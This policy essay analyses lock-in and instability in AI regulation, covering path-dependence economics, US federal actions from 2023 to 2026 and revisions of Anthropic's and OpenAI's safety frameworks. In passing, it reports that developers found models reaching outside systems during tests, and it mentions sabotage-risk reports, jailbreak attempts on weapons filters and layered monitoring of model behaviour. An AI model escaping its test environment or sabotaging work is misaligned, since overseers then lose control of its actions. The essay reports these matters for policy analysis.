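That last safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it, so even a Congress with little interest in regulating AI may fail to override state rules. A federal override also helps only when a state law is too strict. If the law is too weak, Congress has to write a stronger one, which Salib did not expect it to do.

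### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answered that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined the serious cases so narrowly that almost none would exist. In his reading, a third-degree case is one in which everybody could be better off even after all the costs of negotiating and making the change. Sensible people would already have made such a change, so examples will be as scarce as "hens' teeth", and their scarcity is little evidence of how well markets work.

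The "cheap repair" shows what he means. Repealing the useless report would cost $5 million and save $20 million. Now suppose the consultants who prepare the reports lobby to keep their business, and overcoming them would take another $20 million of campaigning and legislative time. If that counts as a cost of switching, the total rises to $25 million and repeal is no longer worthwhile. The error has gone from avoidable to unavoidable because the consultants defended it. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that the costs of arranging a change are costs like any other, so they would presumably count the campaign, but someone worried about lock-in would say the consultants' lobbying is the problem.

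Something like this may have happened on Britain's railways, a case Puffert considers a strong example of inefficiency. Coal travelled in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites research by the historian Peter Scott, who found that larger, modern wagons controlled by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other users owned many of the old wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. Those rules had made sense in the nineteenth century, when wagon owners needed protection from the railways. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries.

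Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that the small wagons saved on road haulage because they suited small deliveries, and Liebowitz and Margolis cite her work with approval. Scott replied that few customers benefited from small deliveries. Even if he is right, nobody has worked out whether the savings from replacing the wagons would have justified the cost of changing the law earlier, so Puffert is unsure whether they count as a third-degree case. He thinks that if they don't, the lesser degrees deserve more attention than Liebowitz and Margolis gave them. The wagons are a more relevant example for AI law than either consumer product, because a legal rule helped keep the old design in use.

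David also objected that his critics ignore the money people spend on living with a bad choice. Early programmers often stored years as two digits, so companies and governments in the late 1990s had to repair their software before 2000. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, put the likely bill at $300 billion. Each repair was a good investment at the time, because starting again would have cost more, but the total was still part of the cost of the original decision.

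This complicates the sceptics' view that frequent revision is reassuring. Suppose officials rescue the monthly report by adding new questions every year, at a cost of $2 million each time. Each revision may be worth making, and the rule will look admirably flexible, even though a different report might never have needed the revisions. The adjustments to the EU's rules that Leicht describes show that lawmakers can correct course, but an assessment of them should also count the work they required.

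In the same paper, David argued that people who believe the winning product is close to the best should have to show it, because economic theory gives no reason to expect the best product to win when products become more attractive as more people use them. He found it circular to argue that a better keyboard cannot exist because firms would already have bought it. His criticism is fair, but it does not establish that the outcome is bad. The costs and benefits of AI law have barely been measured, so the side that does not bear the burden of proof will win most of the other arguments by default.

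David advised governments to gather information and delay commitments that would be hard to reverse, rather than pick winners. Ball could use this advice to answer the charge that his fears are only second-degree. Lawmakers know it is still uncertain whether future models will keep learning after release. A rule that assumes they won't looks like an innocent mistake, but adopting it could be an avoidable error even at the time if the rule would be very hard to undo and the missing information is likely to arrive soon.

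The argument works against rules that are hard to reverse, but early rules need not be. David himself said that governments should weigh the value of waiting for more information against the harm that waiting does to people now. Some information about AI also emerges only when somebody acts. Anthropic, for example, discovered many of the ambiguities in its policy by launching a product under it. A light rule with an expiry date may leave a legislature with more options in three years than no rule would, because the legislature will know more.

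### Why a legislature is not a market

The sceptics' optimism depends on people who can profit from correcting mistakes. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, replied to Liebowitz and Margolis that such people are much harder to find in politics. An inventor with a better video recorder can raise money, sell it and keep the proceeds, but a company that gets a bad law repealed also helps every other company under that law, including those that paid nothing towards the effort. In the "cheap repair", the total net gain is $15 million, but each developer gains only $1.5 million and would prefer that another did the lobbying.

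Competition is also weaker in politics than in markets, because citizens seldom leave a legislature over a bad law the way customers leave a firm over a bad product. Learning is harder because politics has nothing like prices or profits to show quickly that something has gone wrong. If five years pass without a disaster, an AI law may have worked or may have made no difference.

Politicians also have reasons to leave a mistake alone after noticing it. The drawbacks of a change come at once, and the benefits often arrive after the next election. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system. Stockman declined to spend political capital on a problem for 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem".

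Lawmakers often make rules hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. Liebowitz and Margolis cite Williamson's point that politicians may make a bargain hard to alter so that both sides will keep to it, and they allow that the inflexibility may be an unavoidable drawback of the deal. A legislature might, for instance, make a light AI law hard to tighten so that companies stop opposing it. Whether that bargain is sensible depends largely on how quickly the technology changes afterward.

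Pierson concedes that remediability is probably the right standard for policy advice, even though it is too narrow for explaining history. He also notes that governments, unlike markets, can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. He expects this to work mainly when each party could switch easily and the difficulty lies in getting everyone to move together. That would be true of changing a reporting deadline but not of dismantling a licensing agency.

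He explains why bad laws could last but offers much less evidence that they do. He cites research showing that most policies are durable, and he reports that 10 of 40 very large American voluntary associations founded before 1900 still had more than 1 percent of the population as members a century or more after their founding. Such durability is compatible with all three degrees.

Liebowitz and Margolis were cautious about applying their argument to law. In their 1998 article, they wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". They found no full equivalent in politics of the entrepreneur who profits by selling a better solution, and they were "less sanguine" about legal rules that develop out of earlier ones. They did think legislators and voters form a market of sorts, and they offered the work on company statutes as evidence that early versions do not always win, but they did not claim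 to have shown that legislatures correct their mistakes.

Their standard of proof therefore applies to statutes too, as long as nobody treats political obstruction as just another cost. Their expectation that somebody will fix a bad choice applies less well, because it rested on owners, prices and profits, and legislatures have only rough substitutes for these.

The best substitute is lobbying by the companies that a law regulates, which works much better against rules that are too strict than against rules that are too weak. Strict rules cost a few rich developers money every year, and these developers know how much they are losing and are few enough to organise. CSIS found that industry opposition helped to remove compulsory outside evaluation from the Californian and New York bills, although this is evidence of companies' influence before a law passes, not afterwards. Weak rules save the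 same companies money, and most of the millions of people who would gain from strengthening them will not notice the loss unless something goes badly wrong. The sceptics are therefore more convincing about the burdensome rules that Ball fears than about weak rules that leave developers to set their own standards.

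## The case that instability is the greater danger in the United States

The arguments so far concern rules that last long enough for people to build around them, but federal AI policy in the United States rarely has. President Biden regulated frontier models by executive order in 2023, President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and in 2026 Trump's officials began vetting new models. Some critics think these reversals do more harm than any lasting rule would.

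*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, from the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, gives the fullest version of this complaint. It blames a "seesaw approach" for "whiplash" among regulators, companies and the public, and points to the loss of expert staff, contradictory aims, and the influence of outsiders who can reach the president. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, wants "a more stable equilibrium". Noble and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call federal AI safety policy "haphazard at best" in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some companies now yearn for regulation like Biden's.

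Most of these critics are not writing about lock-in. But if they are right, a law that kept the government on one course for several years would be beneficial, which is nearly the opposite of what Ball feared in 2025.

### Federal policy since 2023

Biden's order started from the principle that safe AI needs "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", in the words of the official text on govinfo. It also made developers report on their largest models. Three days after revoking it, Trump told officials to end all of his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The main federal steps were these:

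| Date | Federal action | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Trump revokes it on 20 January 2025 |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and model weights | The department has no ready-made export category for model weights in June 2026 |
| June 2025 | The department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre is still at work a year later |
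| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States keep legislating |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | New York completes its RAISE Act three months later |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of an order on testing frontier models | He signs a revised version on 2 June |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | The models return on 1 July |
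| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord | It creates no legal duties |

The December 2025 order, listed in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI", directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since taken part in a case over Colorado's law. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the Senate had just refused to suspend such laws by statute.

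Federal policy was less erratic than the table suggests. It changed direction twice in three years, and most of the other entries are adjustments or failed attempts. The two changes had different causes. The January 2025 reversal followed an election. The 2026 change followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Trump signed a testing order less than two months later. People who doubt that bad rules last would call that a quick correction. The speed of the response also bears out Ball's prediction, during the SB 1047 debate, that governments would move fast once they saw evidence of danger. How officials then used their new role is harder to defend.

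### The June order and the recall of two models

Trump postponed the May signing hours before the ceremony, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, was instrumental in the delay. Yet *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the May draft and the order Trump signed. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. The final order reduced that to up to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to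 consult.

Under the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to such a model and work with officials to choose the first outside users, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can fix their software before attackers get similar tools. Taking part is voluntary, and a separate clause rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

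Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, which was more tightly held. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios's newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) identified Amazon as the company that raised safety concerns. As DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*, Anthropic suspended both models, and the public had no access to them until 1 July. Ball later complained in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the controls had come "with about 90 minutes' notice".

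The legal basis was weak, partly because of an earlier reversal. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department could in principle have used its list of controlled items. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have added model weights to that list, but Trump's officials rescinded the rule in May 2025. When the administration wanted that power a year later, it had to rely on the theory that giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, which the essay considers a strained fit.

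### De facto licensing

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that the company said government vetting of access should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The following week CNBC cited two people who said that officials now also dictated which companies could have the latest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Developers had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

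In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just seen the government take away a competitor's products.

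Ball reached the same conclusion from the political right. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that the voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary licensing regime, and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including, he thought, the administration. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result the "worst version" of licensing.

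The public evidence for this is mainly two episodes a few weeks apart, a forced withdrawal and a delayed launch. A proper licensing system has an application, published criteria and a way to appeal, and this one may have none of them. The administration reportedly finished its framework for covered models in early August but declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

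The latest federal step takes a more relaxed approach. On 29 September, after several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and told the industry to police itself. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

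### What instability costs

The most direct harm from instability is that companies put off preparing for rules they expect to disappear. Suppose a developer can spend $6 million now on staff and systems that will save it $3 million for each year a federal testing rule lasts. If the rule is certain to last four years, the developer saves $12 million and should make the investment. If there is an even chance after each year that officials will drop the rule, the expected saving over those four years falls to about $5.6 million, and the developer does better to wait. It then never does the safety work it would have done only because of the rule.

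Secret requirements are worse, because the company does not know what to spend the money on and will probably spend some of it on getting to know the right officials. Axios noted about Anthropic's dispute with the administration that without clear rules, companies have to navigate "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". The Brennan Center adds that developers can plead their case directly with the president, and that some gave large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

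Delay also costs the developers revenue. Ball, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), argued that a frontier model earns back its costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay matters. He added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred government-approved companies.

This argument is plausible, but developers' fundraising showed little sign of the effect. Three months after the recall, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors might have paid more under stable rules, but none of these critics estimates the investment lost, either in data centres or in compliance.

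For safety frameworks, the effect on compliance is probably smaller than the critics suggest. The duties to write and follow a framework come from California, New York and the European Union. None of those duties has gone away since Trump returned to office, so a developer that hired people to run its framework in 2025 still needs them.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of three agencies jointly responsible for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The White House also proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million. The cuts at CISA are the best-measured harm in this argument, but they are poor evidence about volatility, because the administration made them on purpose and a consistent government could have done the same. Turnover in the White House fits the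 argument better. By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave within weeks, and the head of policy at the National Cyber Director's office was also leaving.

Losing these experts also matters for lock-in, because the government needs people who can notice that a rule has stopped working and draft a better one. If they leave, correction takes longer, and the government may reverse its policies often but still be slow to fix its mistakes.

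Finally, instability makes the government's promises harder to trust. The administration disclaimed licensing on 2 June and had two models taken off the market on 12 June, so developers and foreign buyers have reason to doubt its next assurance. In July 2025 Trump had set up a programme to promote exports of American AI to allies. Ball told Axios that the "arbitrary" removal of the best models from foreign use showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. At the G7 summit in the same month as the removal, leaders discussed how to avoid depending on American companies, though Axios noted that they could not ignore the leading models either. Nobody has shown that any country bought less American AI as a result.

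### Whether instability rules out lock-in

Safety frameworks can lock in while federal policy keeps changing, because the reversals have nearly all been in executive orders and agency decisions, and the safety-framework laws are state statutes. Federal instability may have helped to entrench those laws. Congress has not replaced or suspended them, which left other states free to copy California's. New York and Illinois went ahead with their own bills after the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The 10^26 figure also outlived the federal order it came from.

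The threat of a federal override could also discourage states from repairing their AI laws. A California legislator has less reason to spend a year improving SB 53 if Congress may suspend it the year after. The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, could undo much of what the states have built if Congress passed it. That possibility makes the state laws less permanent, but until Congress acts, it also gives states a reason not to improve them.

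An informal arrangement can also become entrenched without a statute, although the evidence is only a few months old. Each company that waits for approval makes it riskier for the next one to launch without asking. As the NSA builds its tests, the companies that get early access gain an advantage they have reason to defend. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* described the June order as "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that a government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, and that a safety condition can become a tool for restricting speech. Few administrations would voluntarily give up such leverage, even if they had objected to it while in opposition.

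Secrecy makes this worse, because critics cannot apply the remediability test to criteria they have never seen. The director of the NSA can adjust the threshold for a covered model without going to Congress, which ought to make it easy to correct, but outsiders who might notice a mistake cannot see the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a critique of the framework on Tech Policy Press, recommends that regulators have authority to update their criteria as the technology changes, whether the trigger is a published number or a classified assessment. The government has that flexibility here, but little outside scrutiny to help it judge when to use it.

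The arrangement also seems fragile. J. Benton Heath argued on Just Security in June that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit system without statutory authority, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. In a related dispute, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. A new president could also end the testing programme on the first day in office, as Trump ended Biden's.

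But the courts mainly protect companies that are willing to sue. A developer that delays a launch at the government's "request" has no formal order to challenge, and it may prefer losing a few weeks of sales to spending years in court against its regulator and customer. The arrangement could therefore last a long time even if no judge would uphold it as a formal rule. It is too early to call this lock-in, but it will be lock-in if officials keep the criteria secret for years, even after others have worked out a feasible public system.

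The proposed remedies for instability raise the concern about lock-in again. The Brennan Center and Conner want Congress to pass a law with clear standards, and Conner would add court review of any decision to restrict a model. Ball's proposal, as the AI education company SmarterX summarises it, is to stop vetting individual models and have government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. This would be more predictable than a phone call from the Commerce Department, but it would also write the developer-authored framework into federal law and give auditors a stake in keeping it there. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Ball has since joined OpenAI, so both proposals now come from people with a stake in the outcome. The September accord's signatories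 also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn its controls into law.

Critics of instability make a strong case that the federal government has behaved badly since June 2026. They give much less reason to stop worrying about lock-in, because the rules most likely to last are in state law, where there has been much less upheaval, and because they propose writing more rules into law.

### Where the three views part

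People who fear lock-in, people who think the fear overstated, and critics of instability disagree partly about values, such as how to weigh a needless burden against a small chance of catastrophe. They also disagree about facts:

- When a company finds a fault in its safety framework, does it repair the fault or drop the commitment? Frequent revision is reassuring only if it makes the framework better.
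- How long do legislatures take to amend an AI law once a problem is known, and do they still amend it after companies have begun to comply? Changes before a law takes effect say little about what happens later.
- Do officials use the review dates and update clauses in codes, standards and statutes? If they let them pass, Ball's fear gains a lot of ground.
- Do binding federal rules get harder to change once agencies have issued them? If they do, the critics of instability are asking for a cure with serious side effects.
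- Does a serious accident lead governments to replace an entrenched rule, or do they add new rules on top of the old ones?
- Which parts of a framework resist change? A number such as 10^26 may be easy to replace while the practice of letting developers set their own thresholds stays put.
- Would developers invest more in safety under stable federal rules, and will the informal vetting of models outlast the administration that began it? The critics of instability need a yes to the first question. A yes to the second would show that lock-in can happen without any law at all.

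## How often and in what direction companies have revised their frameworks

Companies often edit their safety frameworks but seldom rethink them. The nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came an average of 128 days apart, with a median gap of about 44, but most of the short gaps separate small edits. Anthropic has rewritten the policy only twice, first 392 days after the original version and again 497 days later. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current, so the policy had gone 147 days without a change, the longest gap since the second rewrite.

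The table compares Anthropic's record with OpenAI's. The last column involves some judgement.

| Version | Date | Time since previous version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 days | Rewrite: general requirements replace many detailed ones; new threshold for AI research; more internal and outside checks | Mixed |
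| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 days | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; a promise about future tests disappears | Mixed |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 days | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 days | Rewrite: no implied pause; new Roadmaps and Risk Reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
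| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 days | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause | Clarification |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 days | A separate oversight body can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 days | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Redefinition |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 days | Another definition of the AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports; the company must disclose redactions | Mixed |
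| OpenAI beta | Late 2023 | – | First version | – |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | About 16 months | Rewrite: new risk categories and release rules | Mixed |

Of Anthropic's eight revisions, only one purely tightened the policy and only one purely loosened it. The 2024 rewrite did both. The company added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and sought more outside advice on its assessments. But it also extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped two numerical rules. One had set aside 1 percent of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities. The other had required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, which Anthropic found it could not measure reliably.

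Some of the loosening is easy to miss. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It recorded this in the policy's changelog, but on its website it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and didn't mention the dropped promise.

The threshold for automated AI research has needed the most revision. Anthropic added it in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, merged it again in 3.0 and redefined it in 3.1 and 3.4. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified 37 days later that it meant the rate of progress. That standard is demanding. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms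 three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold growth. In July the company added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

### OpenAI's slower record

OpenAI labelled its first Preparedness Framework a beta version and replaced it about 16 months later, in April 2025. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It still pointed readers to the April 2025 framework, then 504 days old, although OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

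OpenAI presented version 2 as an improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for deciding when it had reduced a risk enough. It also adopted five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

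Version 2 loosened OpenAI's rule on releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but might now release even one that posed a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. Experts disagreed about whether the new framework was better overall. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the structure more sensible and the treatment of misaligned models much improved, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

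Both companies moved in the same direction on one important point by making their promises depend more on what competitors do. Anthropic then went much further in version 3.0 of its framework. These are only two of twelve companies, so they cannot show how the whole industry behaves.

### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0.

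Even in 2023, Anthropic's old promise let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate.

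Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously began with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy called for protection against theft by foreign governments at a higher level of capability. Version 3.0 recommends this protection for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt it alone.

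Anthropic also raised its capability threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only the higher threshold, at which AI greatly accelerates progress, and recommends a formal case rather than requiring one.

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use. It promised to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse regardless of what others did, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

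Anthropic's main argument for the change was that one careful developer cannot make the industry safe. If it stopped while others continued, it argued, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

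### What it added

The new policy adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for security and other safeguards. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If that explanation depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

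The third addition is outside review. The policy requires it only when a model has crossed the high threshold for AI research and the public version of its Risk Report leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

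Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the rewrite at first. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also worried that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They suggested some inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its Roadmap.

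They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They concluded that whether the change was good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how competitors reacted.

There is now some evidence on the first of these. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company met a goal due in January 2027. It had built an automated system that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined at defeating its filters on biological and chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it has also begun to give a METR team employee-like access to its models and safety work, which is much more outside scrutiny than the policy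 currently requires. There is less evidence on competitors.

### Learning or giving way

People who think fears of lock-in are overstated can argue that Anthropic learned from experience: it tried its rules, found which ones did not work and replaced them. A critic can answer that a promise is worth little if the company rewrites it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. On that view, the frameworks are too flexible, and a little lock-in would improve them.

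The timing of the changes helps show whether companies are learning or giving way to pressure. Companies that are learning would change their rules after new evidence appears and sometimes make them stricter, while companies giving way to pressure would loosen a rule when they break it or shortly before it takes effect. Anthropic's record contains both patterns.

The repairs to the AI research threshold are clear cases of learning. So are the Trust's new powers over outside review, which gave Anthropic's management slightly less control. But three other episodes look more like giving way:

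- **October 2024.** Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold buffer. It fixed the techniques by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases it changed or clarified the rule.
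- **May 2025.** Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its next security standard had to stop. It put that standard into effect for the first time in the same month.
- **February 2026.** On 10 February the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold for AI research. Two weeks later version 3.0 abolished that threshold.

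Anthropic had a sensible reason each time. Testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It argued that someone who wanted a model's help making weapons was more likely to trick it into bypassing its safeguards than to steal it, so protecting it from theft by a few skilled employees mattered less. Before dropping the lower research threshold, it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which served some of the same purpose as the formal case. The timing is still suspicious, because Anthropic so often found its requirements mistaken just as they began to constrain it.

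The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic kept one burdensome promise. In May 2025, it could no longer show that its models were below the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards although it was not sure they had crossed it. OpenAI did something similar by designating Astra as Critical when it could have looked for reasons to place the model just below the threshold.

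So companies have kept some costly commitments when they knew how to meet them, but have been more willing to drop those they could not meet without a long delay. This is reassuring about the risk that impractical rules will last, but much less so about the risk that weak ones will. As with lobbying, companies have more to gain from fixing rules that are too strict than rules that are too weak, and Anthropic dropped the implied pause, the most expensive of the old promises.

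On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the implied promise to pause, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But the pause applied only to releases, not to development, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the company's recent voluntary actions "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, Anthropic can end the pause without breaking a written commitment.

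Counting versions also misses steps that a company takes without revising its policy. Anthropic took two of its most demanding steps of 2026, the recent pause and giving METR access, during the 147 days in which the policy's text did not change.

### How a voluntary policy became a "sacred cow"

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and gives the most detailed account of why Anthropic made the change. He had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He credits the old policy with setting a public goal, backed by leadership, that got many teams with other priorities to cooperate on building good filters against weapons requests, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. He considers the record on security mixed, because Anthropic worked hard to prevent theft of its model weights but, he suspects, neglected more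 ordinary protections as a result.

Karnofsky thinks the higher safety levels worked badly. He saw no way to protect models from the most capable governments within about two years without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. The goal seemed out of reach, so it did not motivate people as the earlier one had. Staff also knew that if they declared a model over the threshold, the policy would require a very damaging pause. Karnofsky felt "enormous" pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable, but he did not want them to depend on people resisting that pressure.

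A rule with severe consequences can distort the evidence needed to judge it, which is a real argument for flexibility. Making the rule law would not remove the problem, because a company might then have even more to lose from an unwelcome test result.

Karnofsky had expected people to treat the first policy as a draft. Many instead saw it as a "sacred cow" and regarded any loosening as dishonourable, whether or not the old rule made sense. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Anthropic published it a year later. In the meantime, it made small edits in versions 2.1 and 2.2. He rejects the idea that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. He wants some friction, but less than he met, and wants people to judge each change on its merits.

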